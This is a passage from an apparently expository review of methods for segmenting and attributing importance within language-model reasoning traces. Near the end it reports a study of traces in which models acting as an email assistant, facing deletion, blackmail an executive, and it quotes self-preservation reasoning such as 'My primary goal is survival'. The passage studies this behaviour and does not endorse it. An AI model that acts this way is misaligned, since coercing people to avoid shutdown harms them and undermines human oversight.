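The trained models wrote slightly longer solutions, so shorter text doesn't explain the drop in the number of steps. Having fewer steps means less work for anyone who studies each one. Even with the reduced number, Xiong and colleagues needed about 14 days on eight A100 processors to label their data, because they drew 16 rollouts per step. But they trained only on correct solutions of around 700 tokens. They expect the method to help more with long traces, which blank lines split into over 150 pieces, though they lacked the resources to try it. Long traces also contain false starts and reversals, where "a single purpose" is hardest to apply.

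### One passage under three rules

The invented trace from the first section is short enough to cut by hand:

> The number 66666 has five base-16 digits. Each base-16 digit takes four bits. So the answer should be 5 × 4 = 20.
>
> Wait, the first 6 is 0110, and a leading zero does not count. That removes one bit. So the answer is 19.

| Rule | Number of steps | Where new steps begin | Step that contains the false answer |
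|---|---|---|---|
| Blank line | 2 | "Wait" | The whole first paragraph |
| Sentence | 6 | Every sentence | "So the answer should be 5 × 4 = 20" |
| Transition word | 4 | "So", "Wait", "So" | "So the answer should be 5 × 4 = 20" |

Under the blank-line rule, a grader who marks the first step wrong also marks two true sentences wrong. The sentence rule puts the false answer in its own step, but it separates the remark about the leading zero from "That removes one bit". The transition-word rule also isolates the false answer, and it keeps the two halves of the correction together. It also separates the final answer from the reasons for it.

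Small details of a rule can matter as much as the choice between rules. The piece before the first "So" has only 77 characters, and the piece between "Wait" and the last "So" has only 83. If we add the 100-character minimum that Banfi and colleagues use, each piece merges with the one after it, and the four steps become two, which match the two paragraphs exactly.

### Do the cuts fall where the meaning changes?

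A segmentation can fail by leaving two reasoning moves in one step or by splitting one move into several steps. Not all of the available checks test for both errors.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, cut traces at blank lines and labelled each paragraph with one or more of 17 mental processes, such as deduction, hypothesis generation or self-monitoring. They gave exactly one label to 82.2% of the paragraphs. This is good evidence that a paragraph rarely mixes different activities, but it doesn't show that each paragraph is a complete step, because a long deduction spread over five paragraphs would also give five paragraphs with one label each.

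The other kind of error appears in Hwang, Yun and colleagues' *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026). They sampled 200 blank lines from each of two collections of traces and showed three language models about 35 tokens from either side of each one. The models voted on whether the text continued the same thought or moved to another. For comparison, the models also judged the beginning and end of a single step.

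| Collection | Meaning shifts across a blank line | Meaning shifts within a step |
|---|---|---|
| s1K-1.1 | 33.5% | 2.5% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 28.0% | 1.0% |

A change of thought is many times more likely at a blank line than inside a step, but about two thirds of blank lines don't mark one. At these rates, a trace of 234 steps, the average in s1K-1.1, would have about 78 shifts at blank lines and six inside steps. Cutting at blank lines would catch over 90% of the shifts but produce almost three times as many pieces as there are thoughts. The low rate inside steps may slightly overstate how well blank lines separate thoughts, since a step of 30 tokens has little room for a change of subject.

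Banfi and colleagues compared their parser, which cuts traces at transition words, with GPT-5 Mini on 545 traces that answered difficult science questions. The parser produced an average of 62 steps per trace, and 91.5% of them matched GPT-5 Mini's segmentation. Another 8.4% were too long and should have been divided, and fewer than 0.1% were fragments of a longer step. In 86.7% of traces, at most a tenth of the steps were wrong.

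These errors are the opposite of the blank-line rule's, as expected from a method that merges short pieces. However, GPT-5 Mini also helped choose the words the parser searches for, so some of the agreement may reflect how GPT-5 Mini in particular divides traces into steps. Comparing the parser with human segmentations would be a stronger test.

### When does the choice of cut change a result?

Counting types of step seems fairly reliable however the trace is divided. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on 100 traces, using sentences instead of paragraphs as the units. This gave 1.63 times as many units, but the main behavioural patterns stayed broadly the same. If much of a model's reasoning is deduction, most ways of dividing the text will show it.

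The choice of labels mattered more than the choice of boundaries in this study. When Chen and colleagues merged their 17 labels into five broad groups, some patterns disappeared. For example, proposing a hypothesis and recalling an analogy differed between successful and unsuccessful traces, but the broad group containing both showed no significant overall difference.

Results that depend on the length or number of steps are much more sensitive to how the trace is divided. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, trained a model to reason more briefly and used GPT-5.4 to divide its traces on competition maths into steps. The trained model took about as many steps as the original but used roughly 35% fewer tokens per step on correct answers. They conclude that it expresses the same reasoning more concisely.

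This may well be right, but the argument depends heavily on the segmenter. The length of a trace equals the number of steps times their average length, so when traces become a third shorter, at least one of these must fall. If every step were set at 30 tokens, the whole reduction would show up as fewer steps. Pardinas and colleagues' conclusion requires GPT-5.4 to recognise the same step whether the text is wordy or concise.

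The cut can also decide which parts of a trace a model learns from. In selective training, a model reads the whole trace but learns to predict only the parts that researchers have selected. Wang and colleagues select them with integrated gradients, a method that gives each token a score $a_n$ for how much it raises or lowers the probability of the correct answer. For a segment $S$ with $N$ tokens they calculate

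$$\text{strength}(S) = \frac{\sum_n |a_n|}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{consistency}(S) = \frac{\left|\sum_n a_n\right|}{\sum_n |a_n|}$$

They select segments from strongest to weakest until these account for 70% of the total strength, then remove any with a consistency above 0.8. They reason that a useful passage often contains both support for an answer and doubts about it, while a passage in which every token pushes the same way tends to be shallow.

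Suppose a strong segment has four tokens with scores of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Its consistency is 0, so the model trains on it. If a finer rule cuts the segment in the middle, the token scores stay the same, but each half has a consistency of 1, so the model trains on neither.

Two studies suggest that segments are a better unit than single tokens for choosing what a model trains on. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on selected segments, and it averaged 46.9% on six benchmarks. Training on a similar number of individually selected tokens gave 46.1%, randomly chosen segments gave 45.1%, and full traces gave 44.8%. In Hwang and colleagues' post-training study, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned from a larger one, and the researchers tested excluding the middle 20% of each trace from the learning signal. The model averaged 63.4% when they excluded whole steps, 61.9% when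 they excluded tokens, and 61.2% when they excluded nothing. The gaps and the models are small, and one of the benchmarks has only 30 problems. Neither study shows which way of segmenting a trace works best.

### What happens after the model reaches an answer?

Once a trace is cut into steps, researchers can label each step and track where each label occurs. Hwang and colleagues applied six labels to two collections and found the order one might expect. Planning fell from 33% of opening steps to 6% of closing steps in the first collection, and from 49% to 10% in the second. Conclusions were almost absent until the end, where they made up 30% of steps in the first collection and 28% in the second. Deduction and backtracking were most common in the middle.

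Belkhiter and colleagues related step labels to when the model first had the answer. They had GPT-4o-mini read 100 traces and propose types of step, then merged overlapping types to get 13. To find when the model first had the answer, they stopped each trace after every step and made the model answer immediately. In traces that ended correctly, the first correct answer came within the first 33% of steps on average. This estimate could be too early for multiple-choice questions, since a model that answers after every step has many chances to guess correctly.

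The mix of steps changes at about this point. Restating the problem and recalling definitions are common before the first correct answer and become rarer after it. Verification and final conclusions do the opposite. Belkhiter and colleagues call these constructive and evaluative steps, and use them to calculate a running ratio. If $C_i$ and $E_i$ are the numbers of constructive and evaluative steps so far, then

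$$R_i = \frac{C_i}{C_i + E_i}$$

The ratio starts near 1 and falls when the model begins to check its work. A small classifier labels each step from its text alone, and the program stops the trace when the ratio drops far enough. Belkhiter and colleagues generated complete traces, then worked out where the method would have stopped them. On five standard benchmarks, it would have saved 20–50% of the tokens at similar accuracy. On harder mathematics, saving tokens reduced accuracy more, and the method needed a more cautious threshold.

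The trace about 66666 shows why. If we treat each sentence as a step and, for illustration, label the first two as a restatement and a definition, the ratio after them is 1. The third sentence gives 20 as the answer. If it counts as a final conclusion, the ratio falls to 2/3, and a program that stops below 0.7 would end the trace there, with the wrong answer. Counting the fourth sentence as verification lowers the ratio to 1/2, so a program with a threshold of 0.45 would let the model continue and correct itself.

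Whether to stop early depends on what the checks after an answer achieve. Chen and colleagues found that most are shallow and rarely lead to a substantial revision. The model goes back over its work without analyzing what might have caused an error or whether another strategy would be better. When they prompted for this kind of analysis in 62 cases where self-correction had failed, the model reached the right answer in 43. This suggests that the checks could be more useful than they usually are, so cutting them off is only one way to reduce the waste.

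### Linking the steps

To distinguish a check that corrects a calculation from one that repeats a finished answer, researchers need to record both the step's label and the earlier text it refers to.

Lee and colleagues represent a trace as a graph whose nodes are sentences or parts of sentences and whose links run from earlier to later text. The eight node labels include planning, fact, reasoning, assumption, reflection and conclusion. The fourteen link labels describe relations such as inferring a result, carrying out a plan, starting a check, supporting a claim or attacking it. Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces by hand, and language models then annotated 1,260 more, from five models and three kinds of task. Each node had only 1.3 to 2.0 incoming links on average, even in traces with hundreds of nodes.

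The links show that much of the checking happens before the model reaches an answer. The reasoning models made 19.1 of these local checks per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of a final answer. When a local check led to an explicit correction, 64% of the original steps were valid, compared with 84% of the corrected ones. The corrected steps also contributed to a correct final answer more often, in 20% of cases compared with 5%. So the finding that late checks accomplish little doesn't extend to checking in general. A program that decides when to stop a model by counting "verification" labels, without separating local checks from checks of a final answer, could stop the model during its most useful checking.

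Links also help with deliberately false statements. In a proof by contradiction, a model assumes something false to refute it, and a grader who reads one step at a time might count this as a mistake. Lee and colleagues found 161 patterns of this kind, and 2,514 in which the model worked through cases by assuming each possibility in turn.

Expressions of confidence are also more informative when a link shows which step they refer to. Steps that the models later approved of were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps they expressed uncertainty about and 45.6% for steps they rejected. A monitor could use these reactions as a clue to whether a step is correct, though almost half of the rejected steps were correct.

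The most striking result concerns errors. Lee and colleagues had a language model judge each reasoning step and then followed the links forward from the faulty ones. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of the errors had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was nevertheless correct, and only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. (Whether a judge can reliably find the faulty step is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

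The invented trace contains an error that is hard to classify in this way. One sentence wrongly gives 20 as the answer, and the final sentence corrects it, so there is an attacking link between them. But the model gets 19 by subtracting one from 20, so the false sentence is also a premise of the correct answer. The false sentence contains a correct multiplication and a wrong claim that the product is the answer. Splitting it into these two parts would resolve the difficulty, but that has to happen before anyone draws the links.

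The 79.6% figure also depends on the annotated links, and missing links could make errors look more harmless than they are. Suppose an error reaches the answer through a single chain of five links, and the annotating model finds each link with a probability of 0.87. It will find all five about half the time, and otherwise the error will appear unused. Real graphs often contain several routes to the answer, and models also add links that don't belong, so the actual bias could be smaller.

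The graph describes how a reader would connect the text, which may not be how the network connects it. Bogdan and colleagues measure one sentence's influence on a later one by preventing the model from attending to the earlier sentence. Lee and colleagues used this measure to try to predict the graph's links in one model's competition-maths traces. The predictions were better than chance but not significantly better than linking each step to the steps just before it.

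### Which structures go with failure?

Banfi and colleagues asked if the shape of a graph of reasoning steps can show whether the answer is right. They had Llama-3.1-8B decide whether each step in a trace contributed to each later step, and give each link a type and a strength from 0 to 10. Steps that repeated one another became a single node. A small neural network then used only the positions and links, not the text, to predict whether the final answer was correct.

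| Model that wrote the traces | Prediction from length only | Prediction from a tree of steps | Prediction from the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

The improvement over length matters because wrong answers tend to come with longer traces, so a graph could have been just a complicated way of measuring length. The improvement over the tree is small, and for the first model it is about the size of the variation between different train-test splits.

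The graphs also helped to pick out correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter model answered each of 600 questions five times, and 43.2% of its attempts were correct. Picking the attempt with the most promising graph for each question raised accuracy to 54.5%, and combining the graph with token entropy raised it to 56.1%. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have reached 68.3%.

Banfi and colleagues calculated which steps the small network's predictions depended on. When it correctly predicted that a trace would succeed, these were mostly in the first 20–25% of the steps, where the model states the problem and plans a solution. When it correctly predicted failure, they were nearer the middle, and were often steps with many incoming links, where the model tried to combine several lines of reasoning at once. This analysis explains the small network's predictions, but it doesn't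 show that steps with many incoming links cause wrong answers, since a hard question could produce both.

Some of the crowded steps may also be artifacts of the segmentation. If the parser fails to separate two steps, the combined step receives the incoming links of both, so it would look overloaded even if the model had handled the material in sensible portions. Almost all of the parser's errors are of this kind. Repeating the analysis with finer cuts would show how much of the pattern remains.

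The structure of a trace doesn't reveal every fault. The same approach identified redundant steps with 66.5% accuracy, but it recognised only 7.9% of the steps that contained an outright error, such as a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim. This makes sense because redundancy depends on how a step relates to other steps, whereas a wrong calculation can occupy the same place in an argument as a correct one, so finding the error requires reading the calculation itself.

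### How reliable are the labels?

Researchers measure agreement between annotators with statistics that allow for chance. Cohen's kappa, for example, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Krippendorff's alpha has the same purpose. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The F1 score in the table below combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds.

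| Study | Labels | Agreement between people | Agreement of a model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 17 types of step | — | Kappa 0.811 over all steps, 0.594 averaged over types |
| Lee and colleagues | 8 types of step | Alpha 0.885 | F1 0.865 |
| Lee and colleagues | 14 types of link | Alpha 0.919 | F1 0.646 |
| Banfi and colleagues | 5 types of link, or none | Kappa 0.81 | Kappa 0.82 with a majority of three annotators |

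The trained annotators in the study by Lee and colleagues agreed closely, but one author had already divided the traces into steps. The result shows that annotators can label given steps consistently, but not that they would choose the same steps themselves. Disagreements over boundaries would probably cause more disagreement over labels and links.

The automatic links are less reliable than the human ones. The F1 score of 0.646 comes from a comparison with graphs that people drew independently. When the researchers corrected 30 automatic graphs instead, the score was 0.869. Some of that difference may come from the procedure, since a person editing a draft can easily leave a debatable link unchanged. Banfi and colleagues checked 95 pairs of steps from three traces, and one of their three annotators was a language model.

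Labels for rare step types deserve the most caution. Experts labelled 9,841 of the 277,534 steps in Chen and colleagues' dataset, and a language model labelled the rest. The lower kappa, 0.594, weights every type equally, and the model did worst on uncommon types. These include considering what would have happened otherwise and identifying the cause of an error, which are among the forms of reflection that distinguish a thorough check from a superficial one.

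Chen and colleagues also tested whether their main findings hold in the steps that experts labelled. For four important types of step, they compared how common each was in correct and incorrect traces. For each type, the difference based on the model's labels fell within the range estimated from the expert labels, but all four ranges include zero. For organising information, the model's labels gave a difference of +0.011, and the range from the expert labels was −0.067 to +0.094. The expert labels are therefore compatible with the reported patterns, but also with no difference between correct and incorrect traces.

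## Which sentences change what the model concludes?

To find out which parts of a trace the answer depended on, researchers have to change the trace and check whether the answer changes, because labels and links only describe what the trace contains. Bogdan and colleagues did this one sentence at a time, and they use the term "thought anchors" for sentences with an unusually large influence.

In a post about the work, Bogdan and Macar give another reason for using sentences, which is that each one often states a single proposition. They consider sentences a reasonable starting point and expect that others may find better ways to divide a trace. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) later applied the approach to moral decisions and to influences that a model doesn't mention. In a 2026 talk on that study, Macar and colleagues compared a reasoning model's trace to the activations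 in a forward pass. Both hold intermediate results that later computation uses, so replacing a sentence is a little like changing an activation.

Bogdan and colleagues mainly studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 competition maths problems and chose ten hard ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because no sentence could change the outcome of a problem that the model always solves. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, 20 in all, and ignored everything after the point where over 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

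GPT-4o labeled each sentence by its function. About 33% of the sentences were computation, 20% fact recall, 16% planning and 14% uncertainty management, which includes backtracking. The rest set up the problem, gathered results, checked earlier work or stated the final answer.

### Forcing an early answer

Earlier studies often measured importance by interrupting the model, and Bogdan and colleagues started with this method. After each sentence, they added "Therefore, the final answer is" and had the model complete the answer 100 times. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the KL divergence between the distributions of answers just before and just after it. Computation sentences scored highest.

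### Replacing the sentence

Their main method is resampling. For each sentence $S_i$, they let the model finish reasoning in 100 rollouts that started just after $S_i$ and 100 that started just before it, where the model wrote a replacement $T_i$. They then compared the final answers.

The model often writes much the same sentence again, and such a rollout doesn't show what would happen without it. If 80% of the replacements repeat the original content, the comparison shows only a fifth of the shift that a different sentence would cause. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the rollouts in which the replacement has a different meaning, written $T_i \not\approx S_i$. With $A$ for the final answer after the original sentence and $A'$ for the answer after a replacement,

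$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

To measure counterfactual importance, a program checks whether a replacement sentence differs from the original. It computes an embedding of each sentence and measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The replacement counts as different if the similarity is below 0.8.

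Planning and uncertainty sentences scored highest on this measure, above fact retrieval and computation. The same pattern appeared in another 20 traces from a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

The filter is the weakest part of the method. Its threshold of 0.8 is the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different whether or not a reader would agree. Embeddings also reflect topic and phrasing more than truth. "So the answer is 19" and "So the answer is 20" would probably count as the same sentence, which could hide the importance of some computations. Where the model nearly always repeats itself, few rollouts pass the filter. If only ten pass, a share of one half has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores based on so few rollouts are unreliable.

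### Why do the two methods favour different sentences?

The problem about the bits in 66666 shows why. In the model's actual trace, it counts five digits, multiplies by four and gets 20 in sentence 8 (the numbering starts at zero). It then expresses some doubt, and in sentence 12 it raises the option of checking for a leading zero. In sentence 13 it proposes to "calculate the value of 66666 in decimal". It does this over the next 20 sentences, gets 419,430, and works out in sentence 41 that the answer is 19. It points out the conflict with 20, repeats both calculations, and in sentence 66 suggests that leading zeros explain the difference.

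The share of rollouts that ended in the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13. No other sentence in the trace had higher counterfactual importance. Bogdan and colleagues list five of the replacements the model wrote for sentence 13. Two began converting the number and led to the right answer. The other three led to a wrong answer, though one of them started by noting that the first digit is 0110 in binary, a fact that determines the answer in the invented trace. A single rollout is weak evidence, but it suggests that we can't reliably judge a sentence's importance by reading it.

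Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 gives an accuracy of zero, so this method misses the sentence's effect. At that point, the only answer in the text is 20, and the model has proposed a calculation that would correct it but has not carried it out. The forced answer can change only once the model has done enough of the calculation, so the method attributes the change to the computation sentences.

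In rollouts, the plan affects the answer more than the calculations that follow it. Once the model has decided to convert the number, almost every rollout carries out the conversion. If a researcher removes "6×65536=393216", the model works it out again. A computation can therefore be necessary for the answer and still have almost no counterfactual importance, because an earlier sentence already made it almost certain to occur.

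Forced answers show what the model would answer at a given point, so they suit a program that decides when to stop a model early, like the one Belkhiter and colleagues built. Rollouts are better for finding where the outcome was settled.

### Tracing the effect on later sentences

Rollouts can also show how one sentence affects another. Bogdan and colleagues take a later sentence $S^*$ from the trace and count how often something similar appears with and without $S_i$:

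$$\text{importance}(S_i \to S^*) = P(S^* \text{ appears} \mid S_i) - P(S^* \text{ appears} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)$$

A positive value means that $S_i$ makes the later sentence more likely. In one problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. In an incorrect trace, it counted 187 fours and 98 eights, a difference of 89. The next sentence, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", raised the probability of a sentence announcing a step-by-step review by 0.32. Much later, a decision to recheck the hundreds place raised the probability of the final-answer sentence by 0.41. The earlier sentence that added up the fours had lowered the probability of that recheck by 0.22.

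The measure shows what triggered the checking, but not whether the checking was any good. The model had missed one 4 in the units place. The correct count is 188 and the correct answer is 90, but none of the checks led the model to that answer.

### Looking at attention

The other two methods look inside the network. Each layer of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 40 attention heads, components that each assign their own weights to the earlier tokens. Bogdan and colleagues averaged these weights over all the tokens in a sentence, then computed how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later.

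Most heads spread their attention widely, but some concentrate on a few sentences. The team measured this with kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values account for most of the variation. In a trace of 100 sentences, a head that attends equally to half of them and ignores the rest has a kurtosis of 1, and one that attends to a single sentence has a kurtosis of 98. The heads with the highest values are receiver heads. Kurtosis scores were fairly consistent across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between scores from one half of the problems and scores from the other half. The 16 most concentrated heads also tended to focus on the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads.

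These heads attended most to planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences, and very little to computation. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the same kind of score to another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and also reports that many of the top-scoring sentences are planning or reflection. Both results are about attention, which doesn't by itself show that a sentence affects the answer.

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether receiver heads matter by switching them off and comparing the damage with the damage from switching off other heads in the same layers.

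| Heads switched off (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. By then more than a quarter of all heads are turned off and the model does badly either way, so the test gives modest support for a special role. A sentence's position also affects its score. A later sentence competes for attention with more preceding sentences, but it is closer to the sentences that attend to it. These opposing effects may not cancel out.

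The remaining method, attention suppression, prevents every head from attending to one sentence and leaves the rest of the trace as it is. One pass of the network over a finished trace gives the probabilities at every position, so the researchers can compare the predictions with and without the block. They take the logarithm of the KL divergence at each token and average it over each later sentence. Unlike resampling, suppression aims to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another. The disadvantage is that blocking a sentence gives the network a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

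In the 66666 trace, suppression linked the decision to check the first answer (sentence 12) to the conflicting result (43) and to the explanation about leading zeros (66). It also linked the decimal result (32) to the decision to verify it (46) and to the confirmation (59).

### Do the methods pick out the same sentences?

Macar and colleagues say in their talk that methods using only the text converge with methods that look inside the network. The correlations in Bogdan and colleagues' paper support a much weaker claim.

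| Comparison | Average rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and effect on later sentences in rollouts | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and effect on later sentences under suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Suppression and rollouts, for pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| The same, for pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

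The relationship is real, since the first correlation was positive in 18 of 20 traces and the third in 19, but it is weak. At a correlation of 0.2, two methods agree on which of two sentences ranks higher about 57% of the time (assuming roughly bell-shaped scores), compared with 50% for guessing. At 0.34, they agree about 62% of the time. Noise in the rollouts causes some of the disagreement, so the true agreement is probably higher. The methods also measure somewhat different things, as Bogdan and colleagues point out.

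Rollouts and receiver heads agree more clearly on types of sentence than on individual sentences, because averaging over many sentences removes much of the noise. Planning and uncertainty sentences score high on both measures. Self-checking sentences are an exception because they receive a lot of attention from receiver heads but have low counterfactual importance.

In the running example, the methods only partly agree on which individual sentences matter. Bogdan and Macar name six sentences in the trace that receiver heads attend to most: 20, 34, 42, 46, 59 and 64. Two of these also appear in the suppression links, and two more are next to a sentence that does. Sentence 13, the most important one according to the rollouts, is neither among the six nor in the suppression links. A researcher who used receiver heads instead of rollouts to save compute couldn't expect to find it, though this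 doesn't mean that any of the methods is wrong.

### A replication on legal reasoning

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz tried the methods outside mathematics in a five-day training project in 2026. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 92 criminal cases, and models reasoned about each one before giving a verdict of guilty or innocent. In 18 cases the verdict was ambiguous, meaning each verdict came up at least three times in ten attempts. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to resample sentences in these cases. Replacing some sentences hardly affected the verdicts, while replacing others changed how often each verdict came up by 40 to 100 percentage points.

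Thought anchors exist in legal reasoning too, but in these traces they were mostly sentences that recalled facts. JeaniceK and colleagues suspect that the task explains the difference, since a verdict depends more on weighing many pieces of evidence than on choosing a procedure. This is plausible, but recalling facts was also one of the most common activities in the traces, so many anchors would be sentences of this kind even if they were no more influential than others.

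JeaniceK and colleagues also report that sentences scoring highly on one measure rarely did so on another, and they contrast this with the "high correlations" in the original paper. Their evidence is thin, because they compared the measures by eye on a few examples and used the 70-billion-parameter model for resampling but an 8-billion-parameter one for blocking sentences. The original correlations were low, so the contrast is also mistaken. The one correlation they calculated, between a sentence's importance and the average attention it received, was 0.23. The original paper's figure for receiver heads in mathematics, computed differently, was 0.22, so the two projects agree better than either account suggests.

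The legal traces also reveal a weakness in methods that block a sentence. JeaniceK and colleagues found a strong link between two sentences 16 places apart, but both contained "The prosecution says" and "the threshold". Since language models tend to repeat patterns, a link like this may reflect repeated wording rather than inference. The same could be true of one link in the 66666 trace, because sentences 12 and 66 both mention leading zeros.

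### Attribution within one fixed trace

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, leave aside what the model might have written. Given a particular trace, they want to know which earlier parts made each sentence likely. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes one unit at a time from the question or the trace. It then measures the change in the probability of the exact words that follow. With one deletion per unit, and no penalty in the fit, the influence of unit $i$ on a later unit $j$ with $|y_j|$ tokens comes to

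$$\beta_{ij} = \frac{1}{|y_j|}\Big[\log P(y_j \mid \text{all earlier text}) - \log P(y_j \mid \text{all earlier text except } y_i)\Big]$$

Wei and colleagues also deleted two units at once and fitted a linear model to the results, but this improved the scores only slightly. The units can be sentences, paragraphs or anything else the researcher chooses.

Attention suppression registers any change in the probabilities, including those of words the model didn't write, whereas AttriCoT uses only the words in the trace. AttriCoT differs more from rollouts. Deleting sentence 13 from the 66666 trace would leave the complete decimal calculation in place. The sentence that announces 19 bits would probably remain almost as likely, so sentence 13 would get little credit for it. Nearby sentences would get the credit instead, such as the one that places 419,430 between 2<sup>18</sup> and 2<sup>19</sup>.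 The answers from rollouts and AttriCoT are both correct, because sentence 13 explains why the model did the calculation and the later sentences explain why the result was 19.

Wei and colleagues compared methods by deleting the units that each ranked highest, up to a fifth of the earlier text, and measuring how much less likely the later text became. They tested four models on five sets of problems. On grade-school maths with a distilled Llama model, AttriCoT scored 231, compared with 196 for the best version of Bogdan and colleagues' masking method. On logic puzzles the two were nearly equal, and masking was slightly ahead for one model. The test favours AttriCoT somewhat, because AttriCoT also computes its scores by deleting text and measuring log probabilities.

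GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, scored 136 at best when asked to read the same Llama traces and rank the units. The model that wrote the traces scored at most 107. Asking a language model which steps mattered is therefore a poor substitute for an experiment.

The scores also show when models rely on the question. The question's influence is strong in the first sentences of a trace, falls as the model builds on its own work, and rises again between about 50% and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues think models return to the question at this stage to check an answer, but they have not tested this yet.

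The methods differ greatly in cost. The figures below are for a trace of 144 sentences and a short question.

| Method | What the researcher does | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answers | Stops the trace and demands an answer | 14,400 short completions |
| Counterfactual importance | Lets the model replace the sentence and finish | 14,400 rollouts |
| Receiver heads | Reads the attention weights | 1 pass over the trace |
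| Attention suppression | Blocks attention to a sentence | About 145 passes |
| AttriCoT | Deletes a unit | About 150 passes |

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* trains probes to predict a sentence's importance from activations, so researchers need rollouts only to produce the training data.

### When the removed idea comes back

Replacing a sentence doesn't keep its content out of the trace. If the replacement doesn't mention a leading zero, the model may still mention it three sentences later, and the rollout then ends as it would have anyway. The original sentence looks unimportant even though the idea was essential. Counterfactual importance checks only the replacement sentence, so it can't detect content that reappears later.

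A trace is also only one sample of what the model could write. If the model tried the 66666 problem again, it might never propose a decimal conversion, and a ranking of the sentences in the first trace would do little to explain the second. Macar and colleagues argue that researchers should study the distribution of traces a model could write, and offer two measures that account for ideas that return.

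The first is resilience. After removing a sentence, a program searches the new continuation for the closest match. If it finds one that is similar enough, it resamples from that point and searches again. The number of rounds the idea survives is its resilience. The second measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance, keeps only the rollouts in which the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

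Macar and colleagues tested both on a scenario that Anthropic researchers designed. A model plays an email assistant that learns it will be wiped at 5 p.m. and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models and drew 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

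Some of the traces contain self-preservation sentences, such as "My primary goal is survival", which the researchers conclude look more like rationalisations than causes of the blackmail. All types of sentence had similar importance on the ordinary measure, but on the stricter one, planning sentences scored higher, while self-preservation sentences scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. If half of the rollouts ended in blackmail, those scores would correspond to a shift of two to four percentage points in the blackmail rate. Self-preservation sentences were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

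The high score for planning is partly built into the stricter measure, which selects rollouts by what happens later in them. A rollout that never mentions emailing the executive about his affair is unlikely to end in a threat to do so, whatever the original sentence contributed. This doesn't undermine the result for self-preservation, because outcomes hardly changed even in rollouts that never returned to the subject.

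The experiment shows that stating the survival motive made little difference, but the motive could still have an effect without appearing in the text. With every sentence about survival deleted from the trace, the model still has the instructions to consider what its situation means for its ability to pursue its goals, and the emails announcing the wipe. Macar and colleagues make a similar point and describe the finding as suggestive, not definitive.

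### Who should write the replacement?

Macar and colleagues call an inserted sentence on-policy if they obtained it by resampling the model from the point of insertion, and off-policy if the model wouldn't plausibly have written it there.

The researchers compared on-policy and off-policy sentences by inserting ones that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or questions about ethics. The off-policy sentences came from the researchers, other models, or the same model in a different trace, and all three kinds had average effects close to zero. The on-policy sentences had larger effects and eliminated blackmail for some targets. This gives one possible reason why the models in von Recum and colleagues' study mostly recovered from false facts and random characters: the additions didn't fit, so the models ignored or corrected them.

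The researchers also examined the text immediately around each insertion to see whether the model ignored the new sentence or changed its plan. (The remaining cases acknowledged the sentence but kept to the plan.)

| Task | Ignored: handwritten | Ignored: on-policy | Changed plan: handwritten | Changed plan: on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
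| Maths | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

The advantage disappears in maths, where the model was more likely to ignore its own sentences than handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on context. In the blackmail scenario, the on-policy sentences may have had larger effects partly because they were more specific. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could apply to anything, whereas the on-policy "However, that's speculative" responds to the idea just before it.

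### A hint spread over many sentences

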